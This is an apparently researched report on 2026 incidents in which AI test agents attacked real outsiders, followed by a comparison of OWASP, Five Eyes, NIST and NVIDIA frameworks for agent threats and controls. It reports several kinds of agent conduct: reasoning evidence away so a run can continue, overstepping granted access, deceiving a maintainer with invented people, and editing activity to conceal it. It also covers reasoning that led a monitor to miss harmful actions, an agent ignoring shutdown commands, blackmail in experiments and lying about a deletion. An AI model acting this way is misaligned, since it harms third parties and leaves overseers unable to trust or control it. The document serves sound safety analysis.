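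The test environment automatically shut down the machine that the internal research model was targeting. The model ran many checks on whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica, and attacked machines near its old target. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model that stopped was the newest of the three. But when the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

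The research model would probably have given up much earlier if it had been able to. When the researchers gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, in every rerun it used the command within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

The early version of Opus 4.6 did have such a command, but it didn't work. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, the model tried to quit eight times during the run. Between attempts, it found an outsider's machine and treated it as part of the exercise. The model raised the possibility that the machine belonged to somebody unconnected with the test in only 1% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, mainly because the model tried to stop, though Anthropic has studied this case in less depth.

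### How Anthropic's verdict changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had been told there was no internet, so they had some reason to think the real systems were simulated.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls the alignment problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. The confession by Replit's agent was weak evidence for the same reason.

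The later verdict is more credible because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to Anthropic. Even so, the company found no sign in these four incidents that a model pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid what it had done. It regards the incidents as severe cases of faults it already knew about.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it now says it was a mistake to leave out impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. It had trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

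Biased reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat them as not real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not always work, though. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model eventually wrote that it had done harm.

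### Internet access that AISI had granted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its test agents internet access. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended the runs within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

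In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were alert.

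AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

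AISI (2026) discussed the incident again in October, listing alignment failures among the contributing causes. It also stressed that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

Mythos 5 did not cover its tracks in Anthropic's test, but it altered evidence in AISI's. Anthropic's reassurance therefore applies only to that one run, because the model does not consistently avoid concealment.

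### Misalignment, unintended autonomy or configuration error

A configuration error is a fault in the set-up, so it can occur alongside either of the agent's own faults. The table shows how the definitions used so far apply to three causes.

| Cause | Best example | Configuration error | Unintended autonomy | Goal misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator created a false belief | Early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Weak case |
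| The model reasoned away a doubt | Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model overreached with access it had been given | Mythos 5 in AISI's test | In some prompts, but not in the access | Yes | Yes |

The term "unintended autonomy" fits every case, because nobody meant these agents to act against outsiders, so it is a poor guide to what went wrong inside the model. "Goal misalignment" separates the cases better, although in the broad sense even the early Opus 4.6 was misaligned when it mistook an outsider's machine for part of the exercise. The set-up was mostly to blame for that mistake, because the operator had told the model there was no internet access and had given it an exit that didn't work.

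For the others, the experiments help to show what would have stopped them, a question the Replit case also raised. The internal research model stopped in every rerun when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. Its mistaken belief that the target wasn't real therefore explains much of its behaviour, even if it reached that belief too conveniently. Opus 4.7 stopped when it learned that it had no permission, which suggests that it had misread the task and made the problem worse by not asking. Mythos 5 mostly carried on after admitting that the target might be real. Anthropic ranks the cases similarly, with Mythos 5 as the most serious.

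AISI's case is harder to judge. AISI knowingly took a risk by giving the agent internet access. The agent then used that access to deceive people, which nobody had asked it to do and its task did not require. The deception is easier to excuse if the agent thought those people were fictional. But because it had real internet access, it had less reason to assume this than the models in Anthropic's tests did.

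The causes also need different fixes. In August, Anthropic advised its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim misleads the model, because every real website then looks like evidence of a simulation. The instruction still applies even if someone has left the connection open.

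However, instructions can become less effective during a long run. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns had passed since the reminder.

### What one run in 23,500 means

Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, a rate of 0.0043%, or about one in 23,500. This rate excludes a seventh harmful run, from the January incident, because it came from a separate batch. Dividing all seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider scan would not give a meaningful rate, because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

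In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's runs. The two rates are compatible, because AISI gave every agent a hard task and an open connection, whereas few of Anthropic's runs may have combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach or defeat. If a model attacked outsiders in 21% of the runs where it had the opportunity, and only one run in 4,900 provided one, its overall rate would be about one in 23,500. A low rate per run may therefore mean only that opportunities were rare, and a different set-up could make them common.

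Even at a rate as low as one in 23,500, a million runs would include about 43 attacks. These attacks would probably come in clusters, as when four runs of Opus 4.7 all mistook the same company for their target.

The number of incidents also says little about the damage. Suppose 99 harmful runs in 100 cost the victims $10,000 each, and the other one costs $100 million. The average cost is

0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $100,000,000 = $1,009,900,

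and almost all of it comes from the rare case. A company that had seen six harmful runs would have a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of having seen only the cheap kind. If it took those as typical, it would underestimate the average cost by a factor of about 100.

Mythos 5's package could easily have done much more harm. It was available to anyone for a little under an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. If a popular program had depended on a package of that name, the same run could have reached many ordinary users.

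### Newer models in a weakened sandbox

In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with results from a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

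This is good evidence that the newer models are less inclined to take access they were not given, at least in scenarios like these. Anthropic's September tests of two intermediate models support the same conclusion.

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox during coding work | 59% | 15% | 0% |

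In the September figures, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox during coding work but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises, so a low score on one kind of task is not enough to judge its safety. In those harmful runs it had correctly said that the environment was simulated, so the result can't show what it would do if it mistook the real internet for a simulation.

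Mythos 5.2 raises the same difficulty, because it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The 3.1% rate is also not negligible, since a thousand runs in an equally weak sandbox would include about 31 in which the model used something outside it. The rate does not measure how much harm those runs would do or how often real sandboxes are that weak.

Anthropic also now knows what to look for. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, lists a section on publishing harmful material to public package registries among the new features of the Mythos 5.2 report. Such tests should catch a repeat of the incident in which Mythos 5 published its package to PyPI, a public registry, but they may miss a failure that nobody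 has seen yet.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so METR's investigation matters. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets staff share confidential information with it, for an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It has published two other reports on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. A November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

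## How OWASP and government agencies classify agent threats

A company that wants to prepare for incidents like these can start from a published list of threats. OWASP, the software security community, released one for AI agents in December 2025, and six government agencies released another in May 2026. Both include harm that begins with the agent itself, but under different headings, and "rogue agent" means something different in each.

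### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP (2025) developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts. The table summarises the entries, drawing mostly on January 2026 slides by John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project. The codes come from the name of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

| Code | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do |
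| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent ends up with more authority than it should have |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a poisoned or fake tool, model or outside agent |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted falsehoods distort the agent's later work |
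| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent too much |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts independently |

Some entries describe how a problem enters the system, others what the agent does or how the damage spreads, so one incident can fit several. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse. But the hacker inserted the instructions through Amazon's build system, which is a supply chain problem (ASI04). If the code had worked, the instructions would also have replaced the developer's task with the hacker's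 (ASI01). This overlap is harmless when a team uses the list as a checklist, but it would distort any count of incidents by entry.

Most of the descriptions involve an attacker, though a few could also cover accidents. In the slides' example of ASI03, a powerful token leaks from a developer's assistant to a less trusted agent, and an attacker uses that agent to delete private code. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token and deleted a database with no attacker involved. Both cases fit ASI03, and tokens with narrower permissions would have helped in both.

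### Hijacked agents and rogue agents

Goal hijacking always involves an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes it as steering an agent "toward someone else's objectives", for instance with instructions hidden in a PDF, an email or another agent's output. The launch post's example is EchoLeak.

Accounts of the Rogue Agents entry differ on whether an attacker must first have compromised the agent. The security company Snyk's training lesson *Rogue agents* defines them as "malicious or compromised". Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* describes a rogue agent as one that systematically departs from what its operator intended, rather than one that outside input has merely tricked. Zealynx treats the entry as OWASP's general heading for misalignment in deployed agents.

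OWASP's own material describes the agent threat in two ways. A slide by Sotiropoulos, labelled a release candidate, describes "compromised or malicious" agents. A later slide in the same presentation describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised", and the launch post mentions misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

The examples of rogue agents are more consistent than the definitions, because they don't depend on an attacker. Both the launch post and the slides use the Replit incident, which involved no attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes reward hacking, and an agent that deletes backups because that is the most effective way to cut costs. Even Snyk compares rogue agents to a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software deployment left old code running on one server. Snyk points out that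 no outside attacker was involved. An agent can therefore be rogue without having been compromised, and a team that takes the narrower definition literally would leave out Replit, OWASP's main example.

According to the slides, Replit's agent invented a maintenance task, deleted the database, then hid the deletion and lied about it. The public evidence fits a simple mistake better than it fits a "rogue" agent.

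Snyk's distinction between the two entries is more useful. It says ASI10 covers what happens once an agent has begun to diverge, whatever the cause. Its example is a fictional agent called Indexer, which reads approved documents and keeps a company's search index up to date.

Indexer reads a poisoned document that looks like an internal memo. The memo recommends broader coverage and treats heavily read pages as the most valuable. Indexer reinterprets its job to match. It starts following links to files outside the approved folders, which its permissions happen to allow, and ranks rarely read documents lower. Other agents come to rely on the larger index. Eventually a compliance review misses a known vulnerability because the security notices no longer appear in searches.

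No single action in this story breaks a rule. Snyk explains the problem with two maps of the company's agents, one showing what each agent has permission to do and the other showing who depends on its output. Indexer's place on the permissions map never changes, but it becomes steadily more important on the dependence map. Security tools usually monitor only permissions, so Snyk recommends that companies also track dependence and regularly check that important kinds of document still turn up in searches.

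Indexer is a case of goal hijacking because somebody planted the memo. Suppose instead that a well-meaning manager had written the same memo about a different search tool, and Indexer had wrongly applied it to itself. That would be goal misalignment, since nobody would have been attacking the company. Indexer would later behave in the same way, and the same checks could catch it. Only the repair at the source would differ, because a tool that detects malicious text isn't designed to stop a well-meaning manager's memo.

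### Least agency

OWASP recommends a principle it calls least agency. The security company Aikido summarises it as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. ThreatLocker, another security company, describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where an agent's independence adds no value. In practice, a company limits which tools an agent can use, when it can use them, and which actions it can take without oversight. Despite its name, the principle therefore covers both agency and autonomy as AWS defines them.

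Least agency extends an older rule, least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. The small firm would apply least privilege by limiting which customer records its inbox assistant can open, and least agency by also considering whether the assistant should choose its own steps at all. If the firm only needs to sort invoices from complaints, one call to a model followed by a fixed rule would be enough, and there would be no agent to hijack or go wrong.

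ThreatLocker argues that filtering inputs does not address what an agent can still do when it is "manipulated, compromised, or simply wrong". Least agency does address this, and its main strength is that a company can apply it without knowing which of the three will happen. It is harder to apply to an agent that is deployed because it can act independently. The fraud monitor in Huang's example has to start its own investigations, so least agency would restrict its tools but leave its autonomy mostly unchanged.

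### A severity score for agent flaws

A company cannot tell from a list of threats which flaw to fix first. Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, takes a CVSS score as the baseline and adjusts it for the agent in which the flaw occurs.

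OWASP reasons that an agent's abilities act as a "force multiplier" for an ordinary flaw. The analyst rates ten "risk amplification factors", and the ratings together produce an agentic risk score. The calculation also uses a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor.

A simplified formula shows how amplification works. It is an illustration, not OWASP's own equation, and it leaves out threat and mitigation. Let B be the baseline score and a the agent's overall amplification, from 0 to 1. The formula closes a share of the gap between the baseline and the maximum:

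score = B + (10 − B) × a.

Suppose a calendar assistant follows instructions hidden in the title of an invitation, and the baseline for this flaw is 6. A read-only assistant might have an amplification of 0.2, and one that starts tasks on its own might have 0.8.

- **Read-only assistant:** 6 + (10 − 6) × 0.2 = 6.8
- **Self-starting agent:** 6 + (10 − 6) × 0.8 = 9.2

The same flaw moves up by 2.4 points, which could easily change which flaws a company fixes first. But with EchoLeak's baseline of 9.3, the two scores would be 9.44 and 9.86, only 0.42 apart. Any score capped at 10 has little room to rise from a high baseline, so it distinguishes agents least well when the flaw is most serious.

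The analyst also has to avoid counting the same danger twice. The CVSS score already reflects whether a flaw lets an attacker read data, alter it or make a system unavailable, so an assistant that can change bookings may get a higher baseline than one that can only read them. If the ability to make changes also raises the amplification, the final score exaggerates the difference between the two assistants.

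OWASP cautions against treating ranks as quantities, which was also a problem with Huang's grid. An agent that scores 9.2 is probably a more urgent problem than one that scores 6.8, but it is not necessarily 35% more dangerous.

### Scoring a harm that has no vulnerability behind it

CVSS scores a flaw partly by how an attacker could reach it, how difficult the attack would be and what access the attacker would need first. These criteria don't properly apply when an agent misreads an instruction that no one has tampered with.

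With a baseline of zero, the simplified formula would still give the self-starting agent a score of 0 + 10 × 0.8 = 8, even if nothing were wrong with it. A formula that multiplied the baseline would instead score too low, giving zero to an agent that had just deleted a company's database.

OWASP partly avoids this problem by treating a missing safeguard as the weakness. In one of its scenarios, a trading agent misinterprets a prompt and begins making risky, unauthorised trades. It ignores commands to shut down, and staff have to disconnect it from the network because there is no independent kill switch. In another, an agent with extensive privileges misreads an instruction to clear a cache as one to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. OWASP also lists faults in an agent's reasoning or alignment among the causes of tool misuse.

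An analyst could score the Replit incident this way by treating the shared database or the unenforced freeze as the vulnerability. The score would help the company decide how urgently to separate its databases, but it would not show how often the agent was likely to make the mistake.

The method works less well for the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments. The model's job was to read and send email, so its access was not a flaw, and no software defect made the threat possible. An analyst could score the lack of supervision, but again the result would not measure how often the model was likely to resort to blackmail.

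The scores do not provide a settled order of priorities either. AIVSS has its own list of ten core risks, which OWASP orders by severity using expert judgement, with tool misuse first and the manipulation of goals and instructions last. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications starts with goal hijacking. Lumenova AI (2026) treats that list as a ranking and calls goal hijacking the total-loss-of-control scenario. The AIVSS list also has no separate entry for rogue agents. A company that based its priorities on the numbering could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two OWASP documents.

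### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts risks into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Risk group | The agencies' scenario |
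|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that nobody has rechecked since start-up, so an attacker who controls one component can reach customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | A malicious employee asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both |
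| Structure | A planning fault makes agents hand tasks back and forth, until one of them picks a bad tool that corrupts the others |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, something goes wrong, and nobody can tell which step caused it |

The last group has no equivalent among OWASP's ten entries. It covers the difficulty of explaining an action afterwards, when logs are long and repetitive and the same prompt can produce different actions. This difficulty is more a reason other threats go unnoticed than a threat itself, but companies need to plan for it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both had to work out the purpose of thousands of recorded actions.

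The agencies put goal misalignment in their behaviour category. Their example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They call this specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. The category also includes agents that misunderstand ambiguous instructions and systems that develop abilities nobody anticipated.

Deception is in the same group. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent what it did to avoid a shutdown, or conceal a vulnerability it should have reported. Agents may also behave differently under evaluation. The agencies describe some of these actions as ones that people "would interpret as" deceptive, which leaves open whether the agent intended anything.

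But much of the behaviour group covers threats that begin with an attacker rather than with the agent's own choices. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. In the group's main scenario, a malicious employee gets an agent to delete logs that the employee has no right to delete. This is a confused deputy problem, which the guidance discusses under privilege.

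The agencies' guidance lists "rogue agents" under structure, but the entry describes a compromised agent that spreads false information to others or exploits their trust, and it names only attacks as causes, such as stolen credentials and tampering with suppliers. Replit's agent is therefore rogue on OWASP's list but misaligned on the agencies' list. The same is true of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had compromised them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats that break-in as evidence of a third category, loss of control.

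"Scope creep" also has two meanings. In the AWS matrix, it means that the agent expands a task beyond the original request. The agencies use it to mean that people have given the agent broader permissions than its job needs, such as letting a calendar assistant read everybody's meetings when it needs only one person's. Companies that combine the lists should define each term beside its entry, because otherwise two teams may record different problems under the same name.

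### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. As with least agency, the first step is to decide whether the job needs an agent.

The advice fits poorly with the rest of the guidance. The agencies begin by observing that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they later recommend requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. The restriction is best read as a starting point, because the agencies tell organisations to expand an agent's access and independence in stages, and to reverse the expansion if the agent fails. Until standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility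 and containment over efficiency.

An Australian case from August 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a task is low-risk. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which cites ABC News, an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

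ASD classifies the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour. There was no attacker, and the assistant did what the user had asked, but by means the user had not approved. It was also a case of unintended autonomy, because the assistant acted beyond the scope anyone had given it.

Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. The danger came from the methods available to the assistant, including a weakness in somebody else's software. The person who lost a place had no part in deciding to use an agent. An organisation that assessed only the task would have approved it, so it also needs to assess what the agent could reach while doing it.

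To address this, the guidance recommends that developers build in controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activity by itself. The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A user could have required the gym assistant to ask before it changed anyone else's booking. That would have helped only if the assistant's tools enforced the rule, since an instruction alone can fail, as it did at Replit.

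Other recommendations also apply whether or not there is an attacker. The agencies advise organisations to compare an agent's current objective with an approved version before it acts. This could detect a hijacked agent or one whose goal had drifted, but it would probably have missed the gym assistant, whose objective stayed the same. The agencies also advise denying an agent write access to its own logs. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate added that oversight might include live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent.

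### NIST's division by cause

Unlike OWASP and the agencies, NIST sorted threats by cause in its January 2026 request for information. Its three categories were hostile input, poisoned models, and models that harm security without adversarial input. EchoLeak fits the first category and the gym assistant the third, although the guidance would put both under behaviour.

A request for information only collects views, so it does not settle how to classify mixed cases, such as the "GO" message one of OpenAI's test agents sent to another.

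NIST has also worked on how to monitor AI systems after deployment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, this work and AISI's are moving towards staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The institute argues that tests before deployment can no longer be the main safeguard, partly because models may suspect that they are being tested. Repeated authorisation resembles the reassessment that Alabi said OpenAI should have made during its tests.

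### A taxonomy with several labels for each threat

A September 2026 survey avoids putting each threat in a single group. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and describe threats along four dimensions, which they write as

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩.

S is the part of the system that the threat affects, such as the agent's memory. B is the boundary through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads. P is the security property that the threat violates, and A is the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels in each dimension.

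Baek and colleagues looked for research on misalignment as well as on attacks, and deliberately did not sort threats into exclusive "internal" and "external" categories. Goal hijacking and goal misalignment can therefore be listed together, with the same label for the affected part. The table applies the four dimensions to one case of each.

| Dimension | EchoLeak | Anthropic's blackmail test |
|---|---|---|
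| Affected part (S) | The model's reasoning | The model's goals and plans |
| Boundary (B) | From outside email into the prompt | None that an adversary crossed |
| Violated property (P) | Confidentiality | None that fits well |
| System tested (A) | One assistant | One agent |

The four dimensions describe an attack's route well, but they fit the misalignment case in the second column poorly. The boundary is meant to record where an adversary's influence enters, and the blackmail test had no adversary. The violated property is also hard to name, because the model had permission to read the emails and harmed a person by making a threat, without needing to damage any data.

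A set of labels also leaves out the order of events. In Snyk's story, the agent Indexer read a memo, changed its understanding of its job and then hid security notices from searches. The labels would include the memo, the agent's reasoning and the missing notices, but would not show which led to which. Huang's cross-layer analysis in MAESTRO keeps that sequence, though it covers misalignment less fully.

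The survey's second aim is to separate threats that people have described from threats that researchers have tested. To do this, Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had released code, data or other materials, together with 11 benchmarks. Most of the evidence concerned attacks on prompts, reasoning, memory and tools, usually with a single agent. They found less evidence on threats that persist, involve people or complex groups of agents, or develop over long tasks. They stress that these findings describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

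A study had to test at least one concrete attack to be among the 22, so an experiment like Anthropic's, in which nobody attacks the agent, would apparently not qualify. The resulting map is a fair guide to which attacks researchers have tried, but not to how well they have tested agents for misalignment, and its list of gaps is therefore incomplete.

### Grouping by effect and by cause

Grouping threats by effect is most useful during an incident. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The people investigating Indexer would have had to restore the missing search results before they knew whether an enemy or a manager had written the memo. Effects are also easier to observe than causes, which may take months to establish and may be misidentified.

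Grouping by cause matters more for prevention. Suppose a company records 20 unauthorised deletions in a year, all classified as tool misuse, and is considering a filter that stops 80% of injected instructions. The filter would have prevented 16 deletions if attackers had caused all 20 with injected instructions, but only four if attackers had caused five that way and the agents' own mistakes had caused the rest. The company cannot tell from the category alone whether the filter is worth buying.

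It is probably best to record both the cause and the effect, and to allow "unknown" as a cause until there is evidence. OWASP's entries and the agencies' groups would work well enough for classifying effects. NIST's three causes are a good start for classifying causes, but "no adversarial input" needs to be divided further because a mistaken fact, a misread instruction and a conflicting goal need different fixes.

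The Five Eyes agencies recommend a method that connects the two. Engineers developed this method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to study accidents. An analyst starts with a loss that the organisation cannot accept, finds the actions that could lead to it, and then asks why each might occur. The agencies favour STPA because dangers in agent systems often come from interactions between parts that work properly by themselves.

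For the firm with the inbox assistant, the loss might be customer records reaching a stranger, and the dangerous action would be sending an email with those records attached. An injected instruction, a misread request or a wrongly guessed address could each cause the assistant to send it. An injection filter would address only the first cause. A rule that blocks the assistant from sending attachments outside the firm would prevent the email in all three cases.

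## Nvidia's proposal to assume the agent is misaligned

NVIDIA has turned the idea behind the attachment rule, a single limit that works whatever the cause, into a general approach to securing agents. *Assume Misalignment: Securing AI Agents Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes designing an agent's environment as if the agent itself might pursue the wrong goal. Under NVIDIA's earlier rule, "assume prompt injection", designers were to expect an attacker.

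### From attackers to agents

In their August 2025 talk, Lynch and Harang warned developers that an attacker might control the model that drives an agent, and told them to choose the agent's tools with that in mind. According to Expert Insights' *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, Harang already wanted designers to guard against hallucinations as well, which can occur without an attacker.

A month later, NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divided an attack into five stages. The attacker studies the system (recon), plants text where a model will read it (poison), gains influence over the model's output (hijack), preserves that influence in memory or a database (persist) and causes a harmful action (impact). NVIDIA suggested defences for each stage.

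Without an attacker, nothing happens in the first two stages. One defence against poisoning, cleaning up public forum posts before a model reads them, would not have helped PocketOS. But the defences at the last stage, such as narrow tools and approval for sensitive actions, work just as well against an agent's own mistakes, and the newer approach mostly extends them.

In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reported four weaknesses its security testers kept finding: missing access controls, tools that can run any code, unrestricted outgoing connections, and passwords or keys stored as plain text. The testers were thinking mainly of attackers, but an agent could accidentally do damage through any of the four.

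NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* appeared in August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed that their test agents had acted against outsiders. It advises designers to treat the model and the software that directs it as possibly "mistaken, compromised, or adversarial", so an attacker is only one of the possible causes of harm.

### Unsafe actions and misaligned behaviour

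The proposal depends on distinguishing unsafe actions from misaligned behaviour. An action is unsafe if it could do harm or breaks a security limit, whatever the agent's goal. Behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what people wanted, even if no single action looks dangerous.

Suppose an AI office assistant has to send a supplier a copy of its contract. The assistant sends a link to the folder where the contract is stored, so the supplier can now read every other supplier's contract too. NVIDIA began its October 2026 description of its monitoring software with this kind of case, in which an agent completes its assignment but crosses a security boundary.

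Suppose a customer-service agent has to reduce the number of open complaints, and closes the ones nobody has answered. That is misaligned behaviour, because the manager wanted satisfied customers. But closing complaints is part of the agent's job, and no security limit forbids it.

A rule against sharing folders with outsiders would have stopped the assistant, but no rule that simple would have stopped the customer-service agent. So despite its name, "assume misalignment" is mainly a defence against unsafe actions, including those that misalignment causes.

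### How instructions get lost

An agent may also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its prompt. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness may replace earlier exchanges with a summary. If the summary includes the task but omits a condition on it, the agent continues without that condition. The OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails had lost its instruction this way. An instruction can also lose influence while still in the prompt, as the reminders to Mythos 5 did within three turns.

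Delegation has a similar effect. When one agent gives part of a task to another, it usually writes a short brief, and the second agent may see nothing else. For example, a manager might tell an agent to prepare a mailing to customers but not to contact anyone in a legal dispute with the company. The agent then asks a second agent to "email the customers on this list" and leaves out the restriction. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving a restriction, the chance that it survived ten handovers would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

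Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports NVIDIA's view that long tasks, bugs, missing tools, undefined instructions and blocked actions all add to the risk of an agent straying. When an agent delegates work, NVIDIA proposes giving each subagent its own restricted environment and an enforced limit on its permissions. The mail system could then refuse messages to customers in a dispute, even if the first agent had not told the subagent about the restriction.

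### Guiding and limiting

NVIDIA divides controls into those that guide an agent's behaviour and those that limit its authority. Guiding controls include prompts, the model's built-in safeguards and the logic of the harness, and they affect what the agent is likely to try. Limiting controls, which determine what the agent can do, belong to the environment it runs in. That environment holds the agent's credentials, checks its requests against a policy and records the results.

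By this division, Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was a guiding control, and a separate development database would have been a limiting one.

NVIDIA considers both kinds necessary but would rely only on limits for a guarantee. Developers build many harnesses to be easy to change, so a harness is a poor place for a rule that nobody should change. Rules in a harness also depend on assumptions about model behaviour that go out of date, as AISI found with its instructions to test agents.

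In NVIDIA's design, the limits are in place before the agent starts, and the agent cannot approve its own request for more access. A monitor that rates how suspicious an agent looks may only tighten the limits. Claude Code's auto mode is hard to judge by this standard because its classifier adds a restriction for users who had turned permission prompts off, but for users who used to approve every command, it grants permission that only a person could grant before.

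### One defence for every cause

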